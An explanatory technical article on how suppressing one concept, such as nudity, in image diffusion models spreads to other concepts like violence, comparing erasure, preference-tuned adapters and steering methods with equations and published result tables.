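# How suppressing one concept spreads to others in image diffusion models

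## What suppression and spillover mean in a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description. It starts with random noise and removes it gradually until an image remains. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, gore and the work of living artists. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much of the research on this subject, was trained on more than two billion captioned images and can produce all of those things.

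Suppression methods change a model, or the way it runs, to make it less likely to produce a given concept, called the target. The target is often nudity, and sometimes an artist's style or a kind of object. A model doesn't store each concept separately, so suppressing one can alter others, an effect called spillover. For example, a model trained to avoid nudity may also produce less violence, which its operator would probably welcome, but it may draw clothed people badly too. Both effects come from the way the model turns words into pictures.

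### From noise to a picture

Training begins with a real image and some random noise. The training program mixes the two:

noisy image = √ᾱ × image + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

Here ᾱ is a number that falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as the step number rises. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Its error is the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise. Once training has made the error small, the network can run the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts a small part of that prediction. This typically repeats around 50 times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as coarse-to-fine, with rough structure appearing before detail.

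Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that expands the grid back into an image. The denoising network works only on the grid, and the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

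Stable Diffusion also has to turn the prompt into numbers, typically with the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between every image and its own caption, and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, or lists of numbers, point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Captions that accompany similar pictures therefore tend to get similar vectors, even if they aren't synonyms.

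The text vectors influence the image through the denoising network's cross-attention layers. These layers compute a query for each location in the partly formed image, and a key and a value for each piece of the prompt. The better a key matches a query, the more its value contributes at that location. The keys and values come from multiplying the text vectors by two weight matrices, which are the same for every prompt. An edit to these matrices meant to suppress "nude" therefore also affects "swimmer" to some degree.

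*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder, so two words with similar representations in early Stable Diffusion may not be equally similar in its successors.

One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly withheld the condition (in their experiments, a class label) during part of training, so that a single network could predict noise both with and without it. At every step of generation the program asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

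guided noise = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the network's noise prediction and s is the guidance scale. Suppose that at one point of the grid the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 7 the program uses 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90. The difference between the two predictions acts as a direction toward what the prompt describes, and much of the work on suppression reverses such a direction for an unwanted concept.

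### Three ways to suppress a concept

Weight editing, usually called concept erasure, changes a trained model so that a concept's name no longer produces the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) did this using only a short text such as "Van Gogh" and no images. Over 1,000 training steps, the method pushed the model's noise prediction for that text away from the concept, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. Because the change is in the weights, a person who downloads the model cannot simply switch it off, as people did with the image filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion.

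Preference training uses examples of good and bad output. For *AlignGuard* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues had a language model write pairs of unsafe and safe prompts that differed as little as possible, and generated a picture from each prompt. They then trained the image model to favor the safe picture even under the unsafe prompt. The loss falls when the model gets better than a frozen copy at denoising the safe picture and worse than the copy at denoising the unsafe one. A second term makes the same comparison under the safe prompt, so that the model keeps following ordinary requests. Reward training, as in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), uses scores instead of pairs. A scoring program rates the model's pictures, and training moves the model toward pictures that score well.

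Steering changes the image as it is being generated, without changing the model's weights. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction to the usual two, based on a text describing what should not appear. After several warm-up steps that let the composition settle, it subtracts a push toward the unwanted content at each step, but only in the parts of the grid where the prompt is leading toward that content. With medium settings, a nude figure tended to come out in a bikini; stronger settings added more clothing, up to something like a dress. Newer image generators often use a transformer as the denoising network, and *SHIFT* (2026) steers those by adjusting the network's internal activations.

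Anyone who trains a model against a concept must also decide how many of its weights to touch. Liu and colleagues used low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the program adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

Full training of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix would adjust a million numbers. A rank-4 adapter has a B of 1,000 by 4 and an A of 4 by 1,000, so training it adjusts only 8,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the weights or subtract it again. This makes LoRA useful for studying spillover, because researchers can test the same base model first with an adapter that suppresses nudity and then with one that suppresses violence, keeping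 everything else equal.

### Wanted and unwanted spread

Researchers measure spillover with held-out concepts, which they leave out of the suppression and use only for testing. A held-out concept may be harmful or benign, and the people running the model may or may not want the suppression to reach it, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Spread wanted | Spread unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful concept** | A children's app suppresses nudity, and gore becomes rarer too | A horror-game studio suppresses nudity, and the blood it needs disappears |
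| **Benign concept** | A developer erases "dog", and beagles go with it | A developer erases Van Gogh's style, and other painters' styles fade |

The top row covers cross-category transfer, in which suppressing one kind of harm also suppresses another. The same measured drop in gore can belong in either column, depending on what the model is for. Training against nudity could also make violence more common, which would still be spillover, and a safety team would badly want to know about it.

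Beagles are harmless, but a model that still draws them has not really lost the concept of a dog, so the bottom-left cell is a test of whether erasure was thorough. The bottom-right cell is benign spillover, the loss or damage of harmless concepts that were meant to survive. The Van Gogh example comes from a real experiment. Gandikota and colleagues found that other artists' styles changed little when they edited only the cross-attention layers, but editing the remaining layers instead removed features of Van Gogh's style from pictures in many other styles.

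### Why suppression might carry across

Spillover should be most likely between neighboring concepts, but concepts can be close in more than one way. "Nude" and "undressed" are close in meaning. Blood and spilled red paint look alike, although the words have little in common. Other concepts are close because they often appear together in the training data. Knives are an awkward case because the same object can appear in both safe and unsafe pictures. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a kitchen with knives in it, which is safe, and a scene of harassment with a knife, which is not.

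Schramowski and colleagues found an example of co-occurrence when they gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts of the form "[country] body" for 50 countries, made 100 images for each, and ran a nudity detector on the results. On average, 35% of the images were explicit, but for Japan the figure was above 75%. They then looked at the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" by CLIP's measure. About 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Steering at the strong setting cut the rate for Japan to 12.0%, near the new average of 9.25%, though countries with more nudity before still tended to have more afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52). Suppressing nudity therefore changed the images produced by a word that refers only to geography, in this case for the better. A cruder method might also weaken the depiction of Japanese people, and a count of nude images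 would not reveal it.

Suppression can spread to other concepts through text vectors. A rank-1 adapter on a matrix that receives text vectors adds a fixed vector b to the matrix's output, multiplied by the dot product of the incoming text vector and a second fixed vector a. Suppose training has made a point in exactly the same direction as the vector for "nude". A word whose vector has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "nude" then receives 80% of the change that "nude" receives, and one with a similarity of 0.1 receives 10%. Real adapters have higher rank and sit in many layers, and a prompt supplies many vectors, so the proportions are unlikely to be this exact. But some leakage is the default, and preventing it takes an additional measure, such as training on harmless prompts at the same time.

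The other way suppression can spread is through shared visual features. Gandikota and colleagues mapped which attention layers contributed to a picture of a car. What cross-attention contributed depended on whether the prompt included the word "car". Self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information with each other, contributed car features with or without the word. Editing self-attention layers can therefore affect any picture with the relevant visual features, whatever the prompt. This helps suppress nudity, which often appears unrequested, but it could also affect pictures of swimmers, wrestlers and babies.

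It is much less clear that either route connects nudity to violence. Naked skin and open wounds both involve bodies, and the two may well appear together on the web often enough for a model to link them. But when Liu and colleagues designed a way to merge their adapters, they assumed that the weights responsible for violent content, such as blood, would be different from those responsible for naked skin. If they are right, training against one harm should have little effect on the other. This was a working assumption, not a finding, and whether it holds is the main question that the experiments on cross-category transfer can settle.

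### The measuring instruments

The usual test bed for harmful images is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their steering method. They collected its 4,703 user-written prompts by searching a public gallery of generated images for 26 keywords. The prompts are sorted into hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Only 1.5% of them count as toxic text, so most of the harmful content appears without the prompt explicitly asking for it. A prompt can belong to several categories, so the "violence" and "sexual" samples can overlap.

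NudeNet is a detector that marks exposed body parts in an image. Researchers choose which parts count and how confident the detector must be, so totals from different papers should not be compared directly. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) lists 809 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts, 424 of them armpits, bellies and feet. *SafeDiffusion-R1* lists 646 for the same model and prompts.

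Q16 covers a wider range of inappropriate content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it by tuning CLIP on photographs that volunteers had rated from immoral to moral. It marks an image as inappropriate or not, but doesn't classify the type of harm. Q16 is weak on pornography because those photographs included hardly any explicit nudity, so researchers commonly pair it with NudeNet. The inappropriate rate is the share of images that either detector marks. If a nude figure disappears from an image made with a "violence" prompt, the violence score can fall even though the violence hasn't changed. This problem is separate from the detectors' own errors.

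Two further measures track the model's general performance. FID, the Fréchet inception distance from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), runs real and generated images through a recognition network and compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features; lower is better. CLIP score, in the version from *CLIPScore* (2021), is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of an image and its caption, with negative values set to zero; higher is better. Both average over thousands of everyday captions, so they could barely change even if the model lost one neighboring concept entirely. FID can also get worse when viewers see no harm. The strongest steering setting of Schramowski and colleagues raised it from 14.43 to 18.76, yet in about 64% of comparisons people judged the steered picture at least as good as the original.

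### The transfer ratio

Papers report cross-category results in different units and from different starting points. To put them on one scale, the later cases use a transfer ratio, calculated from the published tables:

transfer ratio = relative fall in the untrained category ÷ relative fall in the trained category

Suppose a developer trains a model to suppress nudity, and the inappropriate rate on sexual prompts drops from 40% to 10%, a relative fall of 75%. On violent prompts, which the training never included, the rate drops from 50% to 35%, a relative fall of 30%. The transfer ratio is the untrained harm's relative fall divided by the trained harm's, or 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, a ratio of 1 means both harms fell by the same proportion, and a negative ratio means the untrained harm rose. Relative falls are the fairer comparison because the categories start at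 different levels. In unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate ranges from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

The ratio becomes erratic when the trained category itself barely moved, because the divisor is then close to zero. It also cannot separate real transfer from general damage, since a model that produces only gray blur would score close to 1. Finally, it is evidence of transfer only if the untrained category was not itself a target. Schramowski and colleagues, for example, steered away from a text that named twenty things, including nudity, violence, blood and weapons. Their strongest setting cut the rate on sexual prompts from 35% to 6% and on violent prompts from 43% to 14%, but the resulting ratio of 0.81 is not evidence of transfer because violence was also a target.

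## Erasing nudity and measuring violence

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress a single word, "nudity", and then tested it on all seven harm categories of I2P. The results are in one appendix table and get little discussion in the paper. They are a good place to start because the training did not target the other six categories and was done at three strengths.

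### The training target

The method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, begins with probabilities. Write P\*(x) for the probability that the original model produces image x, and P\*(c|x) for the probability, implied by the same model, that image x shows concept c. The edited model should produce each image with probability

P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c|x)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model produces two images equally often, but one has a 90% chance of counting as nudity and the other has a 10% chance. At η = 1, the edited model should produce the 90% image nine times less often than the 10% image. At η = 3 the factor is 729, and at η = 10 it is about 3.5 billion.

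Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a diffusion model. But training needs only the gradient of their logarithm, which is the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. By Bayes' rule, P\*(c|x) equals P\*(x|c) × P\*(c) / P\*(x). Because P\*(c) is the same for every image, it drops out of the gradient, leaving

∇ log P(x) = ∇ log P\*(x) − η × [∇ log P\*(x|c) − ∇ log P\*(x)]

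At a given noise level, each of these gradients is the network's noise prediction multiplied by the same negative number. Putting the predictions in place of the gradients gives the training target:

target for "nudity" = ε\*(no prompt) − η × [ε\*("nudity") − ε\*(no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. If the original prediction at one point is again 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the target is 0.10 at η = 1, −0.10 at η = 3 and −0.80 at η = 10. Guidance later amplifies this reversed difference. With a guidance scale of 7 and η = 1, the program would use 0.20 + 7 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.50, if the edit has left the no-prompt prediction unchanged.

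At each training step, the edited model partly denoises an image under the prompt "nudity". The frozen original model predicts the noise in that image with and without the prompt, and training moves the edited model's prediction toward a target computed from those two predictions. The loss has no other term, so it doesn't train the model to keep drawing swimmers, gas pumps or sword fights as well as before. The main protection for other concepts is therefore the choice of which layers to edit.

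### Prompt layers or all the others

Gandikota and colleagues tried editing two different sets of layers. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and ESD-u edits all the others.

The effect of an ESD-x edit depends on the prompt, though not on its exact words. In one test, the researchers erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images and the edited models in 38 on average. So even the narrower method affects prompts with a similar meaning. It has less effect on prompts that share only a broad category with the erased one. In another test, 13 people rated how well generated pictures matched the styles of four modern artists and the series "Ajin: Demi-Human", on a scale of 1 to 5. The unedited model averaged 3.21. ESD-x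 lowered this to 1.12 for the erased style, but only to 2.92 for styles it had not erased.

That selectivity is a drawback when erasing nudity, because I2P prompts rarely mention it explicitly. The researchers therefore used ESD-u. At η = 1, it cut the number of I2P images with exposed body parts, as detected by NudeNet, by 83%, from 796 to 134.

### Seven harms, one target

The appendix table gives the inappropriate rate in each category. All the edited models in it had "nudity" as their only target, except the one in the last column, whose target was the list of twenty harms that Schramowski and colleagues used for steering.

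| Category | Original | ESD-u, η = 1 | ESD-u, η = 3 | ESD-u, η = 10 | ESD-x, η = 3 | ESD-u on full list, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
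| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Rates fell for every untrained category in every edited model. In all four models trained only on "nudity", violence fell least relative to its starting level. At η = 1, its rate dropped by 14%, compared with 54% for sexual prompts, a transfer ratio of 0.26. The ratio was 0.39 for shocking content, 0.69 for hate and almost 1 for harassment.

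The last column shows that naming violence among the targets, at the same strength, reduced its rate by 0.19. Erasing "nudity" alone reduced it by 0.06, about a third as much. The longer list worked almost as well on sexual prompts, where the rate was 0.17 instead of 0.16. A developer who wanted less violence would therefore have done much better to name it than to rely on transfer from "nudity".

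ESD-x had a transfer ratio of only 0.14 for violence. This fits the idea that erasing nudity also reduces violence mainly through visual features the two share, which ESD-x mostly leaves unchanged, and less through the text of the prompt. But the ratio is based on a drop from 0.43 to 0.41, which could easily be due to chance.

Small differences in this table are generally suspect. The rates for the original model are identical to those reported by Schramowski and colleagues, as are the rates for two settings of their steering method. Gandikota and colleagues therefore seem to have copied the baseline rates and compared them with rates from images they generated themselves. The harassment rate also rises from 0.16 to 0.18 and then falls to 0.15 as η increases, which suggests random variation of at least a few hundredths.

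Even a real drop of 0.06 in the violence score doesn't necessarily mean the images show less bloodshed. Removing a nude figure can lower the score by itself, and I2P's violence prompts came from searches for "humiliation" and "suffering" as well as "violence" and "violence acts".

### More transfer or a broken model

Transfer to violence and damage to harmless images both grew with η. To measure the damage, Gandikota and colleagues used each nudity-erased model to generate 1,000 images of each of ten objects, including golf balls, churches and gas pumps, and checked whether an image classifier recognized the objects.

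| | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity erased, by NudeNet count | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Relative fall on sexual prompts | 54% | 66% | 77% |
| Relative fall on violence prompts | 14% | 21% | 40% |
| Transfer ratio for violence | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Loss of object accuracy | 7% | 14% | 34% |

Between η = 3 and η = 10, the share of nudity erased rose by only four points, while the relative fall in violence nearly doubled and the loss of object accuracy more than doubled. The fall in violence thus grew along with the loss of object accuracy. It should have leveled off, as the erasure of nudity did, if violence were falling because the model represents it together with nudity. Subtracting the loss of object accuracy from the fall in violence leaves about 7 points at η = 1, 7 at η = 3 and 6 at η = 10.

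This subtraction is crude, since failing to draw a recognizable gas pump is different from failing to draw a fight. It may also overstate transfer, because the paper doesn't specify whether the accuracy losses are relative or in percentage points. If they are in points, a loss of 34 from the original model's accuracy of about 78% is a relative loss of 44%, which is more than the fall in violence. In either case, the growth of the transfer ratio from 0.26 to 0.51 looks mostly like damage to the model. Only the modest fall in violence already present at η = 1 could be genuine transfer.

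The usual quality scores would not have revealed much of this. At η = 3, object accuracy had fallen 14%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions had fallen only from 0.1592 to 0.1586 (on the cosine scale, without the factor of 2.5). FID worsened from 14.50 to 17.27, but at η = 1 it improved to 13.68 even though object accuracy had already fallen. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that erasing nudity may have brought the model closer to the reference photographs, which contain none.

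Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the harm detectors NudeNet and Q16 often classify the meaningless noise from a collapsed model as safe. They instead used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to classify each picture as fully harmful, partly harmful, safe or not relevant. Rating the η = 10 model's images this way would show how many of its "safe" responses to violence prompts still depict the requested scene.

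The trade-off also appears outside Stable Diffusion. *Obliviate* (2026) applied the same kind of negative guidance to autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. Raising η generally strengthened erasure but hurt image quality, though the usable range of η varied by model. Liquid did best at an η of 2 to 3, while FID for EMU3-Gen worsened sharply as η rose.

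Stable Diffusion 2.0 offers a rough comparison without any erasure step, because its developers filtered sexual images out of the training data. Schramowski and colleagues measured an inappropriate rate of 0.29 on sexual prompts, down from 0.35 for version 1.4. The rate rose from 0.43 to 0.44 on violence prompts and from 0.34 to 0.40 on harassment prompts. The model trained on less nudity was therefore no less violent. However, version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, which could have hidden a modest transfer effect.

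### Measuring the same weights again

In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested an ESD model on I2P again while developing their own steering method. They ran both the original and the edited model themselves, which avoids the problem of the copied baseline, and generated five images per prompt. Their appendix identifies the weights as "ESD-nudity-u-1", meaning ESD-u trained on "nudity" at η = 1. This matches the files that Gandikota and colleagues released, where the only nudity model is an ESD-u at that strength. The new measurement therefore covers only the weakest of the three ESD-u settings, not η = 3 or η = 10.

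On sexual prompts, the new rates were close to the old ones, at 0.38 for the original model and 0.18 for ESD. On violence prompts, the rate fell only from 0.44 to 0.41. This relative fall of 7% is half the earlier figure and lowers the transfer ratio from 0.26 to 0.13. Both violence rates have a margin of ±0.018. If these margins are standard errors and the measurements are independent, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the true difference could well be zero. The fall on sexual prompts, by contrast, is nearly ten times its standard error.

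The harassment result changed even more. Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.16 for ESD at η = 1, but Li and colleagues found 0.27 with what should be the same weights. This lowers the transfer ratio for harassment from almost 1 to 0.39. The 0.11 difference is nearly twice the original violence effect and could come from different random seeds or detector settings. Self-harm, hate and shocking content still fell by about a fifth each in the new test, so some spillover remains, but the evidence for transfer from nudity to violence is weak at this strength.

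Li and colleagues also found more damage. ESD raised FID from the original model's 14.09 to 15.36, so the edit now worsened image quality instead of improving it. The CLIP score, here on a scale of 100, fell from 31.33 to 30.05.

### Two vectors and the harms they did not name

Li and colleagues' method steers Stable Diffusion at the bottleneck layer of its denoising network. The network first shrinks the grid and then expands it, and the bottleneck is the narrowest point, where it holds a block of 1,280 × 8 × 8 numbers. Adding a suitable vector to this block at every denoising step changes what appears in the picture.

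To make an "anti-sexual" vector, the researchers generated pictures for the prompt "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which pushes generation away from that word. They then added noise to the pictures and had the frozen model predict the noise, using the same prompt but no negative prompt. They adjusted only the vector, making the prediction error as small as possible. Since the negative prompt was gone, the vector had to encode the absence of sexual content. They made the "anti-violence" vector the same way, with the prompt "a scene" and the negative prompt "violence".

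Learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it worked less well than adding the "anti-sexual" vector. On I2P's 931 sexual prompts, subtraction lowered the rate from 0.375 to 0.298, while addition lowered it to 0.217.

Li and colleagues made a vector for each of the seven I2P categories and ranked the vectors by performance on a validation set. Their final method used only the top two, sexual content and violence, because adding more pulled the images away from their prompts. They noted that these two might underlie other harms. They tested the pair on the original model and on ESD, for which they relearned the vectors from the edited weights.

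| Category | Original | Original + two vectors | ESD | ESD + two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (named) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Violence (named) | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Hate | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Self-harm | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Shocking | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

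On the original model, the five categories that neither vector targeted fell by 35% on average, almost as much as the 37% average for the two targeted ones. Harassment fell by 47%, more than either targeted category. General damage to the model explains these drops less convincingly than it does for ESD at η = 10. FID rose to 15.98, but the CLIP score stayed at 31.03, so the pictures still matched everyday captions well.

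Much of this spread may have a more mundane explanation. Bullying, self-harm and vandalism can all look violent, so a vector against violence should reduce them even if it affects nothing else. The "anti-violence" vector may also represent something broader, such as a calm scene, because its training pictures were scenes that the model had steered away from violence. The researchers also kept the two best performers out of seven, which favors vectors with wide effects.

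The pair of vectors had much less effect on ESD. Illegal activity, self-harm and the two named harms each fell by about a quarter, but harassment barely changed and shocking content did not change. These last two ended up higher than on the original model with its own pair of vectors, possibly because ESD had already lost most of its nudity. Its pictures would then look much the same with or without "sexual" as a negative prompt, leaving little difference from which to learn the "anti-sexual" vector. If so, that vector probably caused some of the spread to harassment and shocking content on the original model.

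The results for the pair cannot show which vector affected which harm. Comparing them with the test of the "anti-sexual" vector alone gives one clue about transfer from violence to nudity. The rate on sexual prompts was 0.217 with that vector alone and 0.22 with the "anti-violence" vector added, so suppressing violence as well made no measurable difference to nudity.

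## Seven preference-tuned adapters tested on seven harms

*SafetyDPO* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 against each of the seven harm categories in I2P, then tested every adapter on all seven. This shows how suppressing one harm affects the others. Liu and colleagues published the work in 2025 under the name *AlignGuard*.

Each adapter was trained against one harm but reduced the inappropriate rate for all seven, by almost as much on the other six as on its target. That is far more transfer than erasing "nudity" produced. The cause is harder to establish, because the training pictures and the test prompts could both have contributed to the transfer.

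### From 723 concepts to paired pictures

The training data, CoProV2, starts from 723 harmful concepts such as "homicide" and "nude", sorted into the seven categories. Liu and colleagues had a language model write captions for each concept. The captions had to use the exact concept word, stay within 15 words and always be offensive, violent or sexually explicit. One example caption in the instructions describes a gun near a puddle of blood. A language model then rewrote each caption as a safe one, and Stable Diffusion generated an image from each version. This gave 23,690 pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

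The two captions in a pair were supposed to differ as little as possible. But under the rewriting instructions, the new caption had to be "a very positive statement" and could be the opposite of the original. A caption about a street fight might become one about neighbors dancing in the street, when people standing there would have been enough to remove the violence. The resulting pictures can differ in mood, setting and people as well as in the harm.

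Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this problem in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. Swapping unsafe words for safe ones often changed unrelated parts of the picture, leaving a model no way to separate the differences that mattered from the rest. Their method, DUO, makes the safe picture from the unsafe one. It adds noise until only the rough structure is left, then removes the noise using a prompt such as "dressed", with "naked" as a negative prompt. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the same objection to AlignGuard's data in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, citing "drastic semantic shifts" between paired pictures.

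### A preference loss with two terms

AlignGuard and DUO both use direct preference optimization, or DPO, a technique from language models. It begins by imagining that every picture x has a score r(x), and that the chance of someone preferring picture A to picture B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The goal is a model that earns high scores without moving too far from the original. The best such model has probabilities

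p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀ is the original model and β sets how closely the new one must stay to it. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log[p(x)/p₀(x)] plus a constant. The constant cancels when two pictures are compared, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores, and nobody needs to train a separate scoring program.

A diffusion model's probabilities are too hard to calculate, so training uses its denoising errors instead. Write e for the error of the model in training and e₀ for that of a frozen copy:

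d = [e(safe) − e₀(safe)] − [e(unsafe) − e₀(unsafe)]

loss = −log σ(−K × d)

K is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.10 on each picture, and training changes the errors to 0.09 on the safe picture and 0.12 on the unsafe one. Then d = −0.03, and with K = 100 the loss drops to 0.05. Errors of 0.11 and 0.14 would give the same loss, even though the model would be worse than the frozen copy on both pictures.

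AlignGuard's loss has one preference term for the unsafe prompt and one for the safe prompt, and both favor the same safe image over the same unsafe one. The loss therefore doesn't penalize an adapter trained on sexual pairs for weakening violence too, because its training data contain no examples in which a violent image is the preferred one.

The safe-prompt term, meant to protect ordinary requests, also accounted for much of the suppression. When Liu and colleagues left it out, their final model's inappropriate rate rose from 0.07 to 0.16 and its FID worsened from 70.96 to 74.82, although the accompanying text describes the new FID as lower.

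For each category, the researchers trained one rank-4 LoRA adapter, which they call an expert, for 2,000 steps. Each adapter took about two hours to train on a single graphics card.

### All 49 combinations

The table shows the inappropriate rate on CoProV2's test prompts. Each row is a type of prompt, and each column is an adapter, named after the harm it trained against. Bold marks the category each adapter trained on, and each average covers the seven cells above it.

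| Test prompts | No adapter | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal activity | All seven, one joint adapter | All seven, adapters merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | **0.11** | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.15 | **0.16** | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.20 | **0.16** | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
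| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Sexual | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 | **0.16** | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 | **0.19** | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Illegal activity | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | **0.12** | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

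The sexual adapter cut the rate on violence prompts from 0.54 to 0.25, a transfer ratio of 0.76. The same ratio for ESD was 0.26 at its weakest setting and 0.13 when Li and colleagues measured ESD again. The violence adapter had a larger effect on sexual prompts, cutting the rate from 0.54 to 0.18, a transfer ratio of 0.95.

Across the seven adapters, the rate averaged 0.16 on the category each was trained on and 0.19 on the other six, compared with 0.51 for the original model. About 93% of the reduction therefore carried over to harms outside the training data.

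Only the hate and violence adapters were the best of the seven on their own categories. The self-harm adapter tied with the sexual adapter for the worst result on self-harm prompts. The hate adapter scored 0.16 on those prompts and also had the lowest rates for sexual content and illegal activity. Choosing a good adapter made more difference than choosing the matching one. The adapters' averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.24, while training on the category being tested lowered the rate by only 0.02.

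If the 8,000 test prompts were split evenly and each produced one picture, every cell has a standard error of about 0.01. Gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between single cells are therefore meaningless, but chance cannot explain drops of 0.3. Another training run might also change the ranking of the adapters.

General damage is a less likely explanation here than it was for ESD at η = 10. The merged model's FID on everyday captions was 70.96, close to the original's 69.77, and its CLIP score fell from 33.52 to 32.32. But these scores cover only the merged model, so they don't rule out damage in the single adapters. Because the inappropriate rate combines NudeNet with Q16, some of its fall on violence prompts could come from removing nudity.

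### Does shared blood explain it?

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to visual features that the categories share. They note that blood appears in scenes of both violence and self-harm, and that sexual slurs among the hate concepts might explain why the hate adapter did so well on sexual prompts.

The prompts partly support this. The researchers list 21 examples, three for each category. Seven of them mention blood or bleeding, and these are spread across violence, self-harm, shocking content, hate and illegal activity. One of the harassment examples describes a man groping a woman, which overlaps with sexual content. Adapters trained on different categories would therefore be trained on some of the same content.

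But if blood were the main link, the violence and self-harm adapters would affect each other's categories much more than they affect sexual content, and they don't. The self-harm adapter reduced the rate on sexual prompts by 59% and on violence prompts by 52%. The violence adapter's reductions were almost uniform, from 63% for hate to 70% for violence itself, with sexual content at 67%. The sexual adapter comes closer to the expected pattern, reducing sexual content by 70% and violence by 54%, its smallest reduction in any category. Shared features may explain that difference, but they don't explain well why violence still fell by 54%.

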